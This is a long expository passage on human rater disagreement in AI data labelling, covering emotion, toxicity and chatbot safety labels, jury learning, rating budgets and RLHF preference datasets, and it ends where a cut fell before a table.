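Recordings of acted emotion let researchers compare one authoritative label with a vote and with the full distribution of listeners' answers. An actor is told to sound afraid, for instance, so the intended emotion is known, but listeners may hear something else. Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues (2026), in *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition*, used an Italian collection of 6,902 clips with seven categories, including fear, joy and neutral speech. Five listeners had labelled every clip.

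A single listener chose the intended emotion 66% of the time, and the plurality label matched it 79% of the time. If listeners had erred independently and spread their mistakes evenly over the other six categories, the plurality label from five votes would have matched about 92% of the time. Instead, they repeatedly confused certain emotions, especially fear and sadness, joy and surprise, and disgust and sadness.

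| Listeners' votes | Clips | Plurality matches the intended emotion |
|---|---|---|
| All five agree | 1,792 | 100% |
| Four agree | 1,909 | 87% |
| Three agree | 2,070 | 66% |
| Two agree, no tie | 416 | 48% |
| Tie for first place | 715 | 60% |

Whether a mismatch between the emotion an actor intended and the one a listener hears is an error depends on how the labels will be used. If an archive catalogues recordings by the intended emotion, a listener who hears sadness in a clip meant to sound afraid has given the wrong label. A search engine for sad-sounding clips needs labels that match what listeners hear, so the emotion the actor was told to perform may be the wrong label.

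Giordano and colleagues trained small classifiers on top of fixed speech networks, using each kind of label as the target. Averaged over the seven emotions, the best classifier trained on the intended emotion recognised it in 82.5% of clips, while the best one trained on plurality labels matched those labels in 74.6%. These scores measure success at different tasks, so the higher one doesn't make the intended emotion the better label. The plurality labels are also partly arbitrary, because ties went to whichever emotion came first in the dataset's list.

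The next comparison measures how far each classifier's output is from the listeners' votes, using the same sum of squared differences as in the 55–45 example.

| Training target | Matches the plurality | Distance from the five votes |
|---|---|---|
| Intended emotion | 73.9% | 0.272 |
| Plurality label | 73.1% | 0.236 |
| Shares of the five votes | 73.6% | 0.162 |

The choice of target barely changed which emotion the classifiers ranked first, but training on the shares brought their probabilities much closer to the votes. Five listeners are only a sample, and two listeners disagreed about the same clip roughly 44% of the time, so even a classifier that predicted the true shares exactly would have had an average distance of about 0.09 from the votes. Training on the shares instead of the plurality cut the excess over that minimum by about half, from 0.15 to 0.07.

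## Toxicity and chatbot safety: who is asked, and how many

The calculations for ambiguous sentences assumed that a project picks its raters at random from everyone whose opinion counts, which few projects can do. Non-random selection matters more for toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, because people judge these partly by their own values and by whether a remark is aimed at people like them.

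### How recruitment decides the label

Suppose a chatbot repeats a stereotype about a minority group, and a project asks 100 people whether the answer is safe. Thirty of them belong to that group.

| | Raters | "Unsafe" | "Safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 70 | 14 | 56 |
| Smaller group | 30 | 28 | 2 |
| Everyone | 100 | 42 | 58 |

The majority label is "safe", although 93% of the smaller group called the answer unsafe. If the project had recruited 50 people from each group, and each group had answered at its original rate, 57% would have said "unsafe". The label changes to "unsafe" once the smaller group makes up about 41% of raters.

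Adding raters in the same proportions does not help the smaller group. A majority vote of five raters drawn at random from this mix would label the answer unsafe 35% of the time, and a vote of 101 raters only about 5% of the time. If such splits were common, the Dawid-Skene model would also give most of the smaller group low reliability estimates. A soft label would preserve the 42% share of unsafe ratings, but it would be the same if 42% of each group had rated the answer unsafe.

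If 30% of users belong to the smaller group and the target is the most common opinion among all users, "safe" is still the right label. A company that wants to know whether any sizeable group of its users finds the chatbot's answer unsafe needs each group's ratings separately.

Recruitment also affects how much disagreement a dataset contains. For *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic and had three native speakers of each dialect label them for sexism. In a first pilot, they accepted anyone who lived in the relevant country, and some of these participants gave very different answers from the rest. They then also required participants to be nationals of that country and to have been born there. This requirement makes sense if the target is the opinion of people raised in each country, but it excludes immigrants,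 who may read and write the same comments.

Each final panel had two men and one woman, all aged 20 to 31. Whenever the woman disagreed with both men, the majority label was the men's answer.

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues released the DICES dataset in 2023 to make differences between raters easier to study. It contains 350 conversations with chatbots, and 123 raters from a range of recorded backgrounds judged the safety of every one. This complete overlap means that two groups' answers can't differ merely because the groups saw different conversations. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) describe such overlap as rare in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*.

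Even 123 raters are few once a researcher divides them into groups. A group with a tenth of the raters has about twelve people, so the share of them who answer "unsafe" can be nearly as uncertain as the share among ten raters in the toxic-comment example.

### Predicting each rater's answer

A developer who has the individual labels can put off the vote until after training. In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2022) trained one network to predict every rater's label separately. The part of the network that represents the text learns about language from everyone's labels, while a separate output for each rater learns that person's habits from their labels alone.

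On seven tasks with yes-or-no answers, this method performed as well as or better than training on combined labels. The spread of its predicted answers also tracked the raters' disagreement more closely than conventional measures of classifier uncertainty did. A moderation system could use that spread to pass disputed comments to a person.

One output per rater becomes impractical in large datasets. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) mention a hate-speech dataset with more than 8,000 raters and an emotion dataset in which some raters labelled 4,800 items and others only three. They instead group raters who tend to agree.

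The method first calculates kappa for each pair of raters on the items that both labelled. A standard clustering algorithm then groups raters with high agreement, and each cluster votes on its own label for every item. The network has one output per cluster instead of one per person. In a set of Nigerian Pidgin posts, eleven raters formed two clusters of three and one of five. The method needs only anonymous rater numbers, so a project can use it without asking raters about their race, religion or politics.

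Belay and colleagues tested the cluster-based method on 40 datasets in 18 languages, covering sentiment, emotion and hate speech. They report that it classified texts significantly better than either majority-label training or a separate model of each rater. However, they measured success against the majority label, so their results show that clusters help predict the majority's answer, but not how well they preserve minority views.

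The number of clusters is also chosen partly for convenience. Belay and colleagues set it to the smallest number of raters on any item, often three, and prefer odd numbers to avoid ties. A dataset with two groups of like-minded raters would still produce three clusters. If the clusters then vote, a minority that forms one of the three still loses two to one.

### Choosing the panel

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) requires the developer to decide whose answers count. The developer specifies the makeup of a twelve-person jury, such as six women and six men, or a jury with four Black members. The system draws matching raters from the dataset, predicts how each would score a new comment and averages the scores. It repeats this 100 times and reports the median result, along with how often the juries disagreed.

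The predictions come from a network similar to those that recommend films. It combines representations of the comment, the rater, and the groups the rater belongs to. Gordon and colleagues trained it on a public dataset of 107,620 social media comments, each scored by five of 17,280 raters from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). When they counted any score of 1 or more as toxic, two raters of the same comment disagreed 35.9% of the time.

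Five raters per comment are too few to include every group. About 16% of the raters in the test data were Black. If the dataset's makers had assigned comments at random, about 42% of the comments would have had no Black rater. The jury system predicts the missing ratings from how Black raters scored other comments.

Gordon and colleagues asked moderators of online communities to compose a jury for an imaginary platform, and analysed sixteen of these juries. The raters behind the original labels were 74% White, but the moderators gave about three quarters of the seats to non-White jurors, 2.9 times their share in the dataset. Most moderators said they wanted diversity or equal representation, and many gave extra seats to groups that the sample comments attacked.

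On average, the juries reversed 13.6% of an ordinary classifier's verdicts. The reversals tended to involve divisive comments. Two raters disagreed on 46.4% of the comments whose verdict changed, compared with 37.2% of the others.

The comparison changes both the panel and the prediction method, so the 13.6% is not the effect of the panel alone. Gordon and colleagues also used the jury network to predict, for each of 550 comments, the average score of the ten people who had rated it. Its average error was 0.27 points, compared with 0.41 for the ordinary classifier. Two systems that differ this much would probably have disagreed on some verdicts even if the moderators had kept the dataset's own mix of raters.

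The verdict depends on how scores are combined as well as on who sits on the panel. The system averages the jurors' scores and labels a comment toxic if the average is 1 or above. If four jurors give a comment a 4 and eight give it a 0, the average is 1.33, so the system labels the comment toxic. A simple majority vote would have passed it, because two thirds of the jury saw nothing wrong with it.

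A developer can also use the system to exclude people. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a jury of racist raters would produce a racist classifier, and they recommend that companies publish the composition of their juries.

### Differences within groups

People of the same race or gender can disagree, although allocating seats by those traits may seem to assume otherwise. In the chatbot example, a system that gave each group a single opinion would misrepresent the 14 people in the larger group who called the answer unsafe and the two in the smaller group who called it safe.

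Gordon and colleagues removed the raters' identities from their network and kept only the raters' groups to measure how much group membership explains. The table shows the average error in predicting one person's score on the 0–4 scale.

| What the network knows about the rater | Average error |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 |
| Groups only | 0.81 |
| Groups and individual identity | 0.61 |

Information about groups accounts for 0.09 of the 0.29-point improvement, or less than a third. Most of the predictable variation was between individuals in the same group, so the jury system samples real raters and shows where each one falls within the group's range of answers.

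Individual differences in ratings may come partly from scoring habits rather than values. Some people give higher scores to everything, and a network can learn this from the 20 or so comments each person rated. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding or subtracting a fixed amount for each rater made predictions much more accurate.

Differences between groups still matter, though they explain less than differences between individuals. The ordinary classifier represented Black raters' views worst, with an average error of 1.12, compared with 0.87 for White raters and 0.83 for Asian raters. The jury network reduced the error to between 0.60 and 0.65 for all three groups.

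### What happens to the rarer answer

A vote can also discard one type of label more often than others. *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* (Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard, 2024) compared three ways of choosing a gold label for sexist posts: the majority vote, an expert's decision, and a "minority vote" that takes the answer the fewest raters gave. "Minority" here refers to rare answers, not to raters from minority groups.

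One of their datasets divides sexist posts into eleven kinds. Five are easily overlooked, including threats, backhanded compliments and condescending explanations. These five kinds together made up 26.1% of the minority-vote labels, 12.0% of the expert labels and 10.9% of the majority labels.

Pandya and colleagues conclude that lone raters often notice subtle and harmful forms of sexism that others miss. Their comparison with the expert only partly supports this. The expert agreed with the majority label on 84% of posts and with the minority label on 31%. If the expert's label is the target, most of the minority labels were wrong.

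The task format probably caused some of the disagreement. Raters could choose only one kind of sexism per post, but a post that insults an activist and also calls for her punishment fits two. Most raters chose the insult, which was easier to recognise. Letting raters choose several labels would have kept both answers.

The other dataset asked five raters whether a post was sexist at all. Pandya and colleagues trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on each set of labels and counted how many test posts they called sexist:

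| Training labels | Share of test labels | BERT's predictions | RoBERTa's predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 31.5% | 31.5% | 28.3% |
| Minority vote | 34.3% | 43.4% | 48.6% |

A difference of 3 points in the labels became one of 12 or 20 points in the predictions. Pandya and colleagues see this as a sign that models can amplify the bias in their labels. Another possible cause is that using the minority vote reverses the label of every post on which raters disagreed, about a third of the total. The share of posts labeled sexist barely rose, so almost as many labels must have changed from sexist to not sexist as the other way. A model trained on so many reversed labels may make erratic predictions.

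Models trained on majority labels had the opposite problem and predicted rare kinds of sexism too rarely. Condescending explanations made up 3.3% of the majority labels in the first dataset's test data, but both models predicted that label for only 0.15% of posts. When a label has few training examples, training barely penalizes a model for never predicting it.

An expert reviewed 100 disputed posts from the yes-or-no dataset and found a reasonable argument for the minority label in 69 of them. Gendered compliments were a common example, because some readers find them kind and others patronising. In the other 31, the minority label was a mistake that the majority vote removed.

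Soft labels are a less drastic way to preserve dissent than reversing the vote. Bazaid and Zubiaga tested them on their Arabic comments by training classifiers on the share of the three raters who chose each label. The overall score was largely unchanged, but the classifiers matched the raters better on disputed comments and worse on unanimous ones, possibly because learning from split votes made them generally less confident. Neither soft labels nor a separate output for each rater reliably identified which comments were disputed. With three raters, a 2–1 vote may reflect real disagreement or one person's mistake, so the votes gave the classifiers little information for identifying disputed comments.

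Models with similar overall scores also made opposite mistakes. Bazaid and Zubiaga compared the trained classifiers with GPT-5.6 Terra, a general-purpose model. It often flagged religious advice about modest dress and neutral debate about gender roles, while the classifiers missed sexism that was only implied. A platform that chose between them by score alone would not know whether it would remove too much or too little.

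How an evaluator treats disagreement can change which system ranks first. Bazaid and Zubiaga cite a 2023 competition on sexism in English and Spanish tweets, with six raters per tweet. The team that ranked first against the majority labels came between 14th and 16th when the organisers scored systems against the full distribution of the raters' labels.

### More items or more ratings

A project that can pay for a fixed number of ratings has to choose between rating more items and collecting more ratings per item. If N is the number of items and K the number of ratings for each, the budget is N × K. Three to five ratings per item is common. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) trace this custom to research on training data, such as Snow and colleagues' study of crowd workers. They asked whether that many ratings is enough to test which of two models is better.

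No dataset is large enough to try every combination of N and K, so the researchers built a simulator. For each simulated item, it draws the probability of each answer from a distribution fitted to a real dataset, then uses those probabilities to draw K simulated human ratings. In the version for DICES, which has three possible answers, the probabilities average 59%, 10% and 31%.

Model A draws K answers from the same probabilities, so it imitates the human population perfectly. Model B draws from a mixture, typically 70% the human probabilities and 30% random noise. Model A is better by design, and a good test should detect this. The simulator compares both models with the human ratings 1,000 times. It also runs comparisons with the two models' answers mixed at random, so that neither is better. If a lead as large as A's is rare in these mixed comparisons (a p-value of 0.05 or less), the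 budget is sufficient.

The best division depends on how the evaluator scores the models. Accuracy compares each model's most common answer with the most common human answer. Suppose 70% of people would call a conversation safe. Model A also calls it safe 70% of the time, but noise lowers model B's rate to 64%. With one human rating and one answer from each model, A matches the human rating 58.0% of the time and B 55.6%.

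With five ratings per conversation, the gap between the models widens to about 6 points, but the budget covers only a fifth as many conversations. With 101 ratings, the gap nearly vanishes because the most common answer is almost always "safe" for the humans and for both models, which hides B's defect. Adding ratings helps an accuracy test only as long as it steadies the vote faster than it hides the difference between the models.

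Some measures compare whole distributions. Total variation, for example, adds up the differences between a model's share and the human share for each answer. With a single rating, every human share is 0% or 100%, so the measure contains no more information than accuracy. With 100 ratings, model A's share of "safe" answers would differ from the human share by about 5 points on average, just by chance, and model B's by about 7. This makes the defect visible on an item where the vote would have hidden it.

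For DICES, accuracy needed at least 1,000 ratings and worked best with one per conversation, while total variation needed only 500, with 80 per conversation. The pattern was similar for most of the other data, but in one dataset with twelve possible answers, even accuracy worked best with 100 ratings per item.

In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026), from the same team, conclude that one, three or five raters per item are often too few and that projects often need more than ten. An earlier simulation by the team, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024), also found that for numerical ratings, even five to ten per item were not enough for many common measures.

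At 80 ratings per conversation, 500 ratings cover only about six conversations. The advice works in the simulator because model B has the same kind of defect everywhere. A real chatbot might be safe on most subjects but dangerous on one, such as medication, and six conversations could easily miss that subject.

The simulation also draws K responses per item from each model, so some of the benefit of a larger K comes from measuring the models more precisely. A classifier that outputs a probability directly wouldn't need repeated responses. When Pandita and colleagues looked for the narrowest confidence interval instead of the lowest p-value, total variation on DICES did best with seven ratings per conversation, not 80.

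Evidence from translation favours rating more items over collecting more ratings per item. Riley and colleagues compared studies that collected one rating per document with studies that used the same budget to collect two ratings per document for half as many documents. Rankings of translation systems were consistently more stable with one rating per document. Rating more items suits these rankings because they depend on averages over many documents.

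### A budget of 1,000 ratings

Suppose a company wants to know what share of its chatbot's conversations people consider unsafe, averaged over all conversations and raters. If different people rate each conversation, the variance of its estimate is

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{NK}$$

The first term comes from differences between conversations and the second from differences between ratings of the same conversation. With a budget of 1,000 ratings, NK is fixed, so the second term doesn't change. The first term is smallest when N is as large as possible, which means one rating per conversation.

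The formula changes if the same K people rate every conversation. A strict rater then raises the estimate everywhere, and more conversations don't cancel this out. Using σ_r for the spread in strictness and σ_e for what remains, the variance is

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_r^2}{K}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{NK}$$

The table shows the standard error of each estimate in percentage points. It assumes that 30% of all ratings would be "unsafe" and that conversations and raters each vary around this rate with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points.

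| Conversations × ratings | Overall share, different raters | Overall share, same raters | Share for one conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × 1 | 1.4 | 15.1 | 43 |
| 200 × 5 | 1.7 | 6.9 | 19 |
| 50 × 20 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 10 |
| 10 × 100 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 4 |

With a budget of 1,000 ratings and different raters for each conversation, a company gets the best overall figure by collecting one rating for each of 1,000 conversations, but it learns almost nothing about any one of them. If the same people rate every conversation, the best overall figure comes from about 32 raters and 31 conversations. A company that needs to know how divided people are about each conversation should collect at least 20 ratings for each, which limits it to at most 50 conversations.

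### Raters who judge many items

Most datasets fall between these extremes, because each person rates a batch of items. Pandita and colleagues' 2025 simulator drew every rating independently, but their 2026 study resampled the real ratings in DICES. One method drew new raters for each conversation, and the other used the same raters throughout, which keeps each person's habits. As before, model B was a copy of the human ratings with 30% noise.

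The next table gives the smallest budget that detected the difference, and the number of ratings per conversation that worked best within it.

| Measure | New raters for each conversation | Same raters throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the most common answer | 5,000 ratings, 40 each | 5,000 ratings, 40 each |
| Average difference between shares | 1,000 ratings, 40 each | 1,000 ratings, 100 each |
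| Jensen-Shannon distance | 1,000 ratings, 40 each | 1,000 ratings, 100 each |
| Conversations on which A is closer | 1,000 ratings, 100 each | 1,000 ratings, 100 each |

Keeping track of the raters increased the best number of ratings per conversation from 40 to 100 on two of the measures. The budgets in the table stayed the same, but the evidence became weaker. With 5,000 ratings in total, for example, the p-value for accuracy rose from 0.019 to 0.045. The simulation tried no more than 100 ratings per conversation, so the best number could be higher.

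Smaller differences between models are much harder to detect. When model B contained 20% noise instead of 30%, the average difference between shares needed 2,500 ratings to distinguish the models, with the same raters throughout. Accuracy did not distinguish them with any number of ratings up to 50,000.

These results also weaken the earlier advice to use one rating per item for accuracy. On DICES, accuracy now worked best with 40 ratings per conversation and needed five times the budget. One rating per item still worked best on the social media comments that Gordon and colleagues used, but each comment has only five real ratings to resample. When Pandita and colleagues kept only five of the DICES raters, the DICES results looked more like those for the comments. Single ratings may therefore have worked best on the comments because the data had too few raters.

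None of these simulations separates raters by group, and doing so requires even more ratings. To estimate a group's share of "unsafe" answers with a standard error of 10 percentage points, a project needs about 25 raters from that group. If the group makes up 30% of a random panel, that takes about 83 raters per conversation, so a budget of 1,000 ratings covers twelve conversations.

Recruiting 25 people from each of two groups takes only 50 raters, so the same budget covers 20 conversations. The project can still estimate an overall share by weighting the groups' answers 70% and 30%. In the worst case, that estimate has a standard error of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 7.1 for 50 people chosen at random.

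## Comparing chatbot answers: how often raters disagree, and why

Developers often train chatbots on a simpler label than a safety rating. A rater reads a prompt and two answers, then chooses the better one. One prompt in a public dataset is a question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. The first answer is 356 words on factors to consider, and the second is 53 words saying that it depends on the person's taste.

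*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers use these choices. They fit a reward model, which learns to score answers, to all the choices at once. Most use the Bradley-Terry model, in which the difference between two answers' scores determines the probability that a rater prefers one to the other. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. The whole process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

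### One choice per pair

Often only one person judges each pair of answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *Diverging Preferences* that earlier public datasets either had a single rater per item or released only a merged label. *ResponseRank* (2025) treats one label per pair as typical and imitates this by randomly keeping one label per pair from a dataset that has four.

With one rater per pair, there is no vote on any pair, and the developer pools the raters' judgments by fitting the reward model. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs, each with a long and a short answer, and 60% of people would prefer the short one in each pair. If one randomly chosen rater labels each pair, about 600 labels will favor the short answer. A reward model that uses only length will then correctly predict that people prefer the short answer about 60% of the time.

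If five people judge each pair and the dataset keeps only their majority label, about 68% of the labels favor the short answer. With 101 people per pair, about 98% do. Voting on each pair before training therefore makes a modest preference look nearly unanimous. Halpern and colleagues say many prominent projects take this vote and treat the minority's choices as noise.

With only one label per pair, nobody can tell whether people would disagree about the pair or whether the rater misread an answer. The reward model can recover the 60% only if it is trained on many similar pairs and learns what they have in common.

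### Two datasets with several raters

HelpSteer2 and MultiPref each contain about 10,000 pairs of answers, with individual labels from several people. For HelpSteer2, about 1,000 raters in the United States scored answers on a five-point scale for helpfulness and four other qualities. The difference between two answers' helpfulness scores shows which one a rater preferred. For MultiPref, four people compared each pair directly and said whether one answer was slightly better, significantly better, or tied with the other. Two of the four were experts (people with a graduate degree in a relevant field), and two were ordinary crowd workers.

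Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) used at least three raters per answer in *HelpSteer2* because early tests suggested that agreement between raters was crucial for training. The original HelpSteer used one. If the first three helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, two more people rated the answer, and the dataset kept only the three ratings that agreed most closely. If five people scored an answer 0, 0, 3, 4 and 4, it kept 3, 4 and 4, so the dataset no longer showed that two people had found the answer useless.

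The team also clarified its guidelines, removed raters who often disagreed with others, and dropped the roughly 10% of samples whose scores still differed widely. In total, it left out about half of all ratings. Kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.79, but part of this increase was inevitable because the selection removed disagreement. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some differences between raters come from personal preference rather than from misunderstanding the task.

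A reward model trained on HelpSteer2 chose the correct answer 88.8% of the time on a standard test, compared with 66.1% for the same base model trained on the original HelpSteer. HelpSteer2 also had more varied prompts and better answers, so the extra raters may not explain the improvement. The test counts one answer in every pair as correct, so it doesn't measure how a model handles pairs on which people disagree.

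### How many pairs are contested

Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual labels for both datasets, including the HelpSteer2 ratings that the original release had left out. They counted a pair as contested if raters preferred different answers, unless every rater had only a slight preference or called it a tie. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were contested.

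Raters can disagree this often, on a quarter or more of pairs, even when a large majority of people prefer the same answer in each pair. If 90% of people preferred the same answer in every pair, four randomly chosen raters would still disagree on 34% of pairs, and three raters on 27%. Adding raters increases the share of pairs with some disagreement even when opinion stays the same.

A stricter count gives better evidence of real disagreement. In 11% to 15% of pairs, depending on the dataset, at least one rater considered the first answer significantly better and another considered the second significantly better.

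### What the raters disagreed about

Zhang and colleagues also examined samples of contested pairs and sorted them by likely cause of disagreement. A pair could have more than one cause, so the columns add up to more than 100%. The table leaves out a few overlapping types of refusal.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Length or amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
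| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, especially in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Error in an answer | 14% | 24% |

An unclear request can make both answers reasonable. When a user asked a chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server, one answer described the server's qualities and the other displayed a command prompt. Refusals were common in MultiPref partly because some of its prompts came from a collection designed to test whether chatbots are harmless.

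Which raters to use depends on the cause of the disagreement. When the dispute concerns an error, one expert may be better than several lay raters. A computer scientist, for example, is more likely than a lay rater to notice that an answer recommends the wrong algorithm. But a computer science degree doesn't qualify someone to decide whether other people want a 53-word answer or a 356-word one.

The paper's method can't establish its conclusion that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than raters' mistakes. The "error" category covers false or garbled answers that some raters miss or consider less serious, but no category covers raters who click the wrong button or skim both answers. If one answer is much longer, length will look like a plausible cause of the disagreement even if the dissenting rater was careless. The samples were also small. Three of the researchers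 independently labelled 50 pairs from each dataset to check the categories, and their agreement was moderate (kappa just under 0.6).

### Reward models and contested pairs

When raters are evenly divided, a good reward model should give each answer about a 50% chance of winning. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training Bradley-Terry reward models on either the majority label for each pair or every rater's label separately. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small language model from 2024. The table shows the average probability each reward model gave to the answer it ranked higher.

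| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority / every label | HelpSteer2, majority / every label |
|---|---|---|
| Raters agreed on a winner | 79% / 67% | 75% / 72% |
| Most raters called it a tie | 66% / 58% | 67% / 63% |
| Contested | 80% / 66% | 72% / 68% |
| Strong preferences on both sides | 82% / 69% | 73% / 69% |

The models were about as confident on contested pairs as on pairs with an agreed winner. Training on every label made them less confident overall but not noticeably better at recognising contested pairs. They recognised ties to some extent, perhaps because tied answers often resemble each other, while contested answers often differ in an obvious way, such as length.

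A single score per answer also can't show whether users are indifferent or divided. If two answers have the same score, users may not care which one they get, or half may love the first and half the second. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a reward model to predict an average score and a variance for each answer. The difference between two answers' scores then has a bell-shaped distribution. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, and one of at least 1.5 counts as a significant preference.

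Suppose the difference has an average of zero. If its standard deviation is 0.5, the model predicts that 68% of raters will call the pair a tie and almost none will have a significant preference. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that only 20% will call it a tie and 45% will significantly prefer one answer.

This model chose the preferred answer about as accurately as the ordinary models and was better at identifying pairs with significant disagreement. Its AUC for identifying those pairs was 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, where 0.5 is chance. The ordinary models scored between 0.44 and 0.49. The task was still difficult, so developers who need to know which pairs will divide people still need to ask several raters.

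### Expert and lay readers

Some collections of comparisons rely on experts. *MT Bench*, an early set of test questions for chatbots, includes about 3,300 choices between answers from six models. Graduate students who knew the subjects made most of these choices. Ordinary users might have chosen differently, which matters because most chatbots are built for them.

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had writers and lay readers judge the same texts. They asked 28 writers, nearly all from leading graduate writing programs, to imitate passages by well-known authors in 200 to 450 words, and gave three language models the same assignments. Three of the writers and five lay readers then judged each pair of human and AI texts without knowing which was which. Writers did not judge their own work, and a majority vote within each group decided the result.

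When the models had only instructions and sample passages, the writers preferred the human text 82.7% of the time. Chakrabarty and Dhillon then trained one of the models, GPT-4o, on the complete works of 30 of the authors. The writers preferred this version's text to the human text 62% of the time. The lay readers preferred the AI texts in both conditions.

The two groups also gave different reasons. Lay readers mostly mentioned clarity, flow and how easy a text was to follow, while the writers discussed narrative voice, imagery, sentence structure and the inner lives of characters. No outside fact makes the writers' criteria correct for every reader. The expert judges had also written the human texts and had similar training, so their preferences may partly reflect what graduate writing programs teach.

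*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) also found that critics and lay readers give weight to different features. But the two groups came from different datasets and judged different texts, so this is weaker evidence.

Expert skill may explain another of the results. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), which appears to describe a larger version of the same experiment, reports two judgements separately: which text was better written, and which came closer to the style of an original passage that the readers could see.

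| Before training on the authors' books | Writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Better writing | preferred human texts, kappa 0.41 | preferred AI texts, kappa 0.08 |
| Closer to the original style | preferred human texts, kappa 0.58 | no clear preference, kappa 0.10 |

The two groups preferred opposite texts on writing quality, which is consistent with their having different aims. On style, the writers agreed fairly well with one another, while the general readers showed no preference and barely agreed beyond chance. Everyone had the same original for comparison, so the writers probably noticed resemblances that the general readers missed.

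The low kappa for general readers also means that the majority label of five readers is weak evidence about any particular pair, although many such labels together show the group's preference.

### Specialist judgements of emotional support

A user in distress might tell a chatbot that a friend cancelled dinner because she never cared about the friendship. The chatbot can comfort the user without agreeing with this explanation. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, call such agreement "endorsement" and worry that it could reinforce a distressing interpretation, although they did not measure any effect on users.

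Two clinically trained raters coded 60 answers from GPT-5.6, and about three lay raters coded each answer using an adapted version of the same instructions. Both clinical raters found the same form of endorsement in 30 instances, and the lay majority detected 18 of them (60%). When both clinical raters found no endorsement, the lay majority agreed 86% of the time.

The lay raters were looking for a defined behavior, so their misses suggest that they were less skilled at recognising it rather than that they had different preferences. But endorsement was difficult for the specialists too, with a weighted kappa of only 0.40 and a margin of error from 0.04 to 0.64. Counting only the instances on which both specialists agreed also removes the most debatable ones, on which lay raters might have done worse.

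The lay raters scored helpfulness separately. Some answers came from a model told to act as a close friend, and others from the same model told to act as a therapist. The friend version endorsed users' interpretations more often, but the raters gave it a slightly higher average helpfulness score, 2.87 out of 4 compared with 2.78 for the therapist version. Such scores would give a reward model little training signal against endorsement.

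*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) found a similar difference. In 48% of the conversations with replies that experts judged dismissive, at least one crowd worker thought the reply showed understanding or validated the person's feelings. No two experts disagreed this way. The comparison favors the experts somewhat, because it includes only replies that the median expert called dismissive.

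Experts don't always agree with one another more than non-experts do, though. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), a study of sorting texts into categories, used disagreement between language models to identify difficult texts. Experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on the easy texts but only 60% on the difficult ones. Agreement among non-experts fell by a similar amount.

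To tell whether lay raters and experts disagree because of skill or aims, researchers could show the lay raters the experts' reasons and ask them to choose again. Raters who had overlooked a false claim or an endorsement would probably change their answers, as retina specialists did when a colleague pointed out a microaneurysm. Raters who prefer clear prose to vivid imagery would have no reason to change theirs.

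### Raters who disagree with themselves

All these comparisons assume that a rater's choice reflects a preference the rater would express again. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is often untrue. It draws on decades of survey research showing that people answer questions even when they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

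Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets for cases where the same person had rated identical or very similar material more than once. In PRISM, people scored chatbot answers, and in PluriHarms, they scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Two scores counted as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points, which was true of 20% of the 683 pairs of ratings in PRISM and 36% of the 673 in PluriHarms.

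The PluriHarms figure overstates the problem. It is based on seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them one prompt was more harmful than the other, so a careful rater should have scored them differently. On the three pairs whose prompts meant the same thing, 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person gave the maximum harm score to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version.

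In PRISM, the team found 44 cases in which a person gave the same exchange scores at least 15 points apart. They judged that 25 of these reflected no real opinion. One rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. In another 14, the rater could reasonably have applied different criteria each time. One person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54, and may have found it balanced one time and evasive the other.

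Ghafouri and colleagues also found that, in PluriHarms, raters who were more consistent than the median gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

This doesn't show that the new verdicts are better. A person who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may favor strict raters over careful ones. Removing raters at random would also reverse some close votes. The paper leaves open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

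### How instability affects the count

The study measured scores, not choices between two answers, and someone whose scores shift by 15 points may still choose the same answer each time. But the effect of unstable choices is easy to calculate. Let p be the share of people who prefer answer A, and let e be the chance that a rater picks the answer they don't prefer. The share of raters who choose A is then

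$$s=p(1-e)+(1-p)e$$

The next table assumes that e is 10%.

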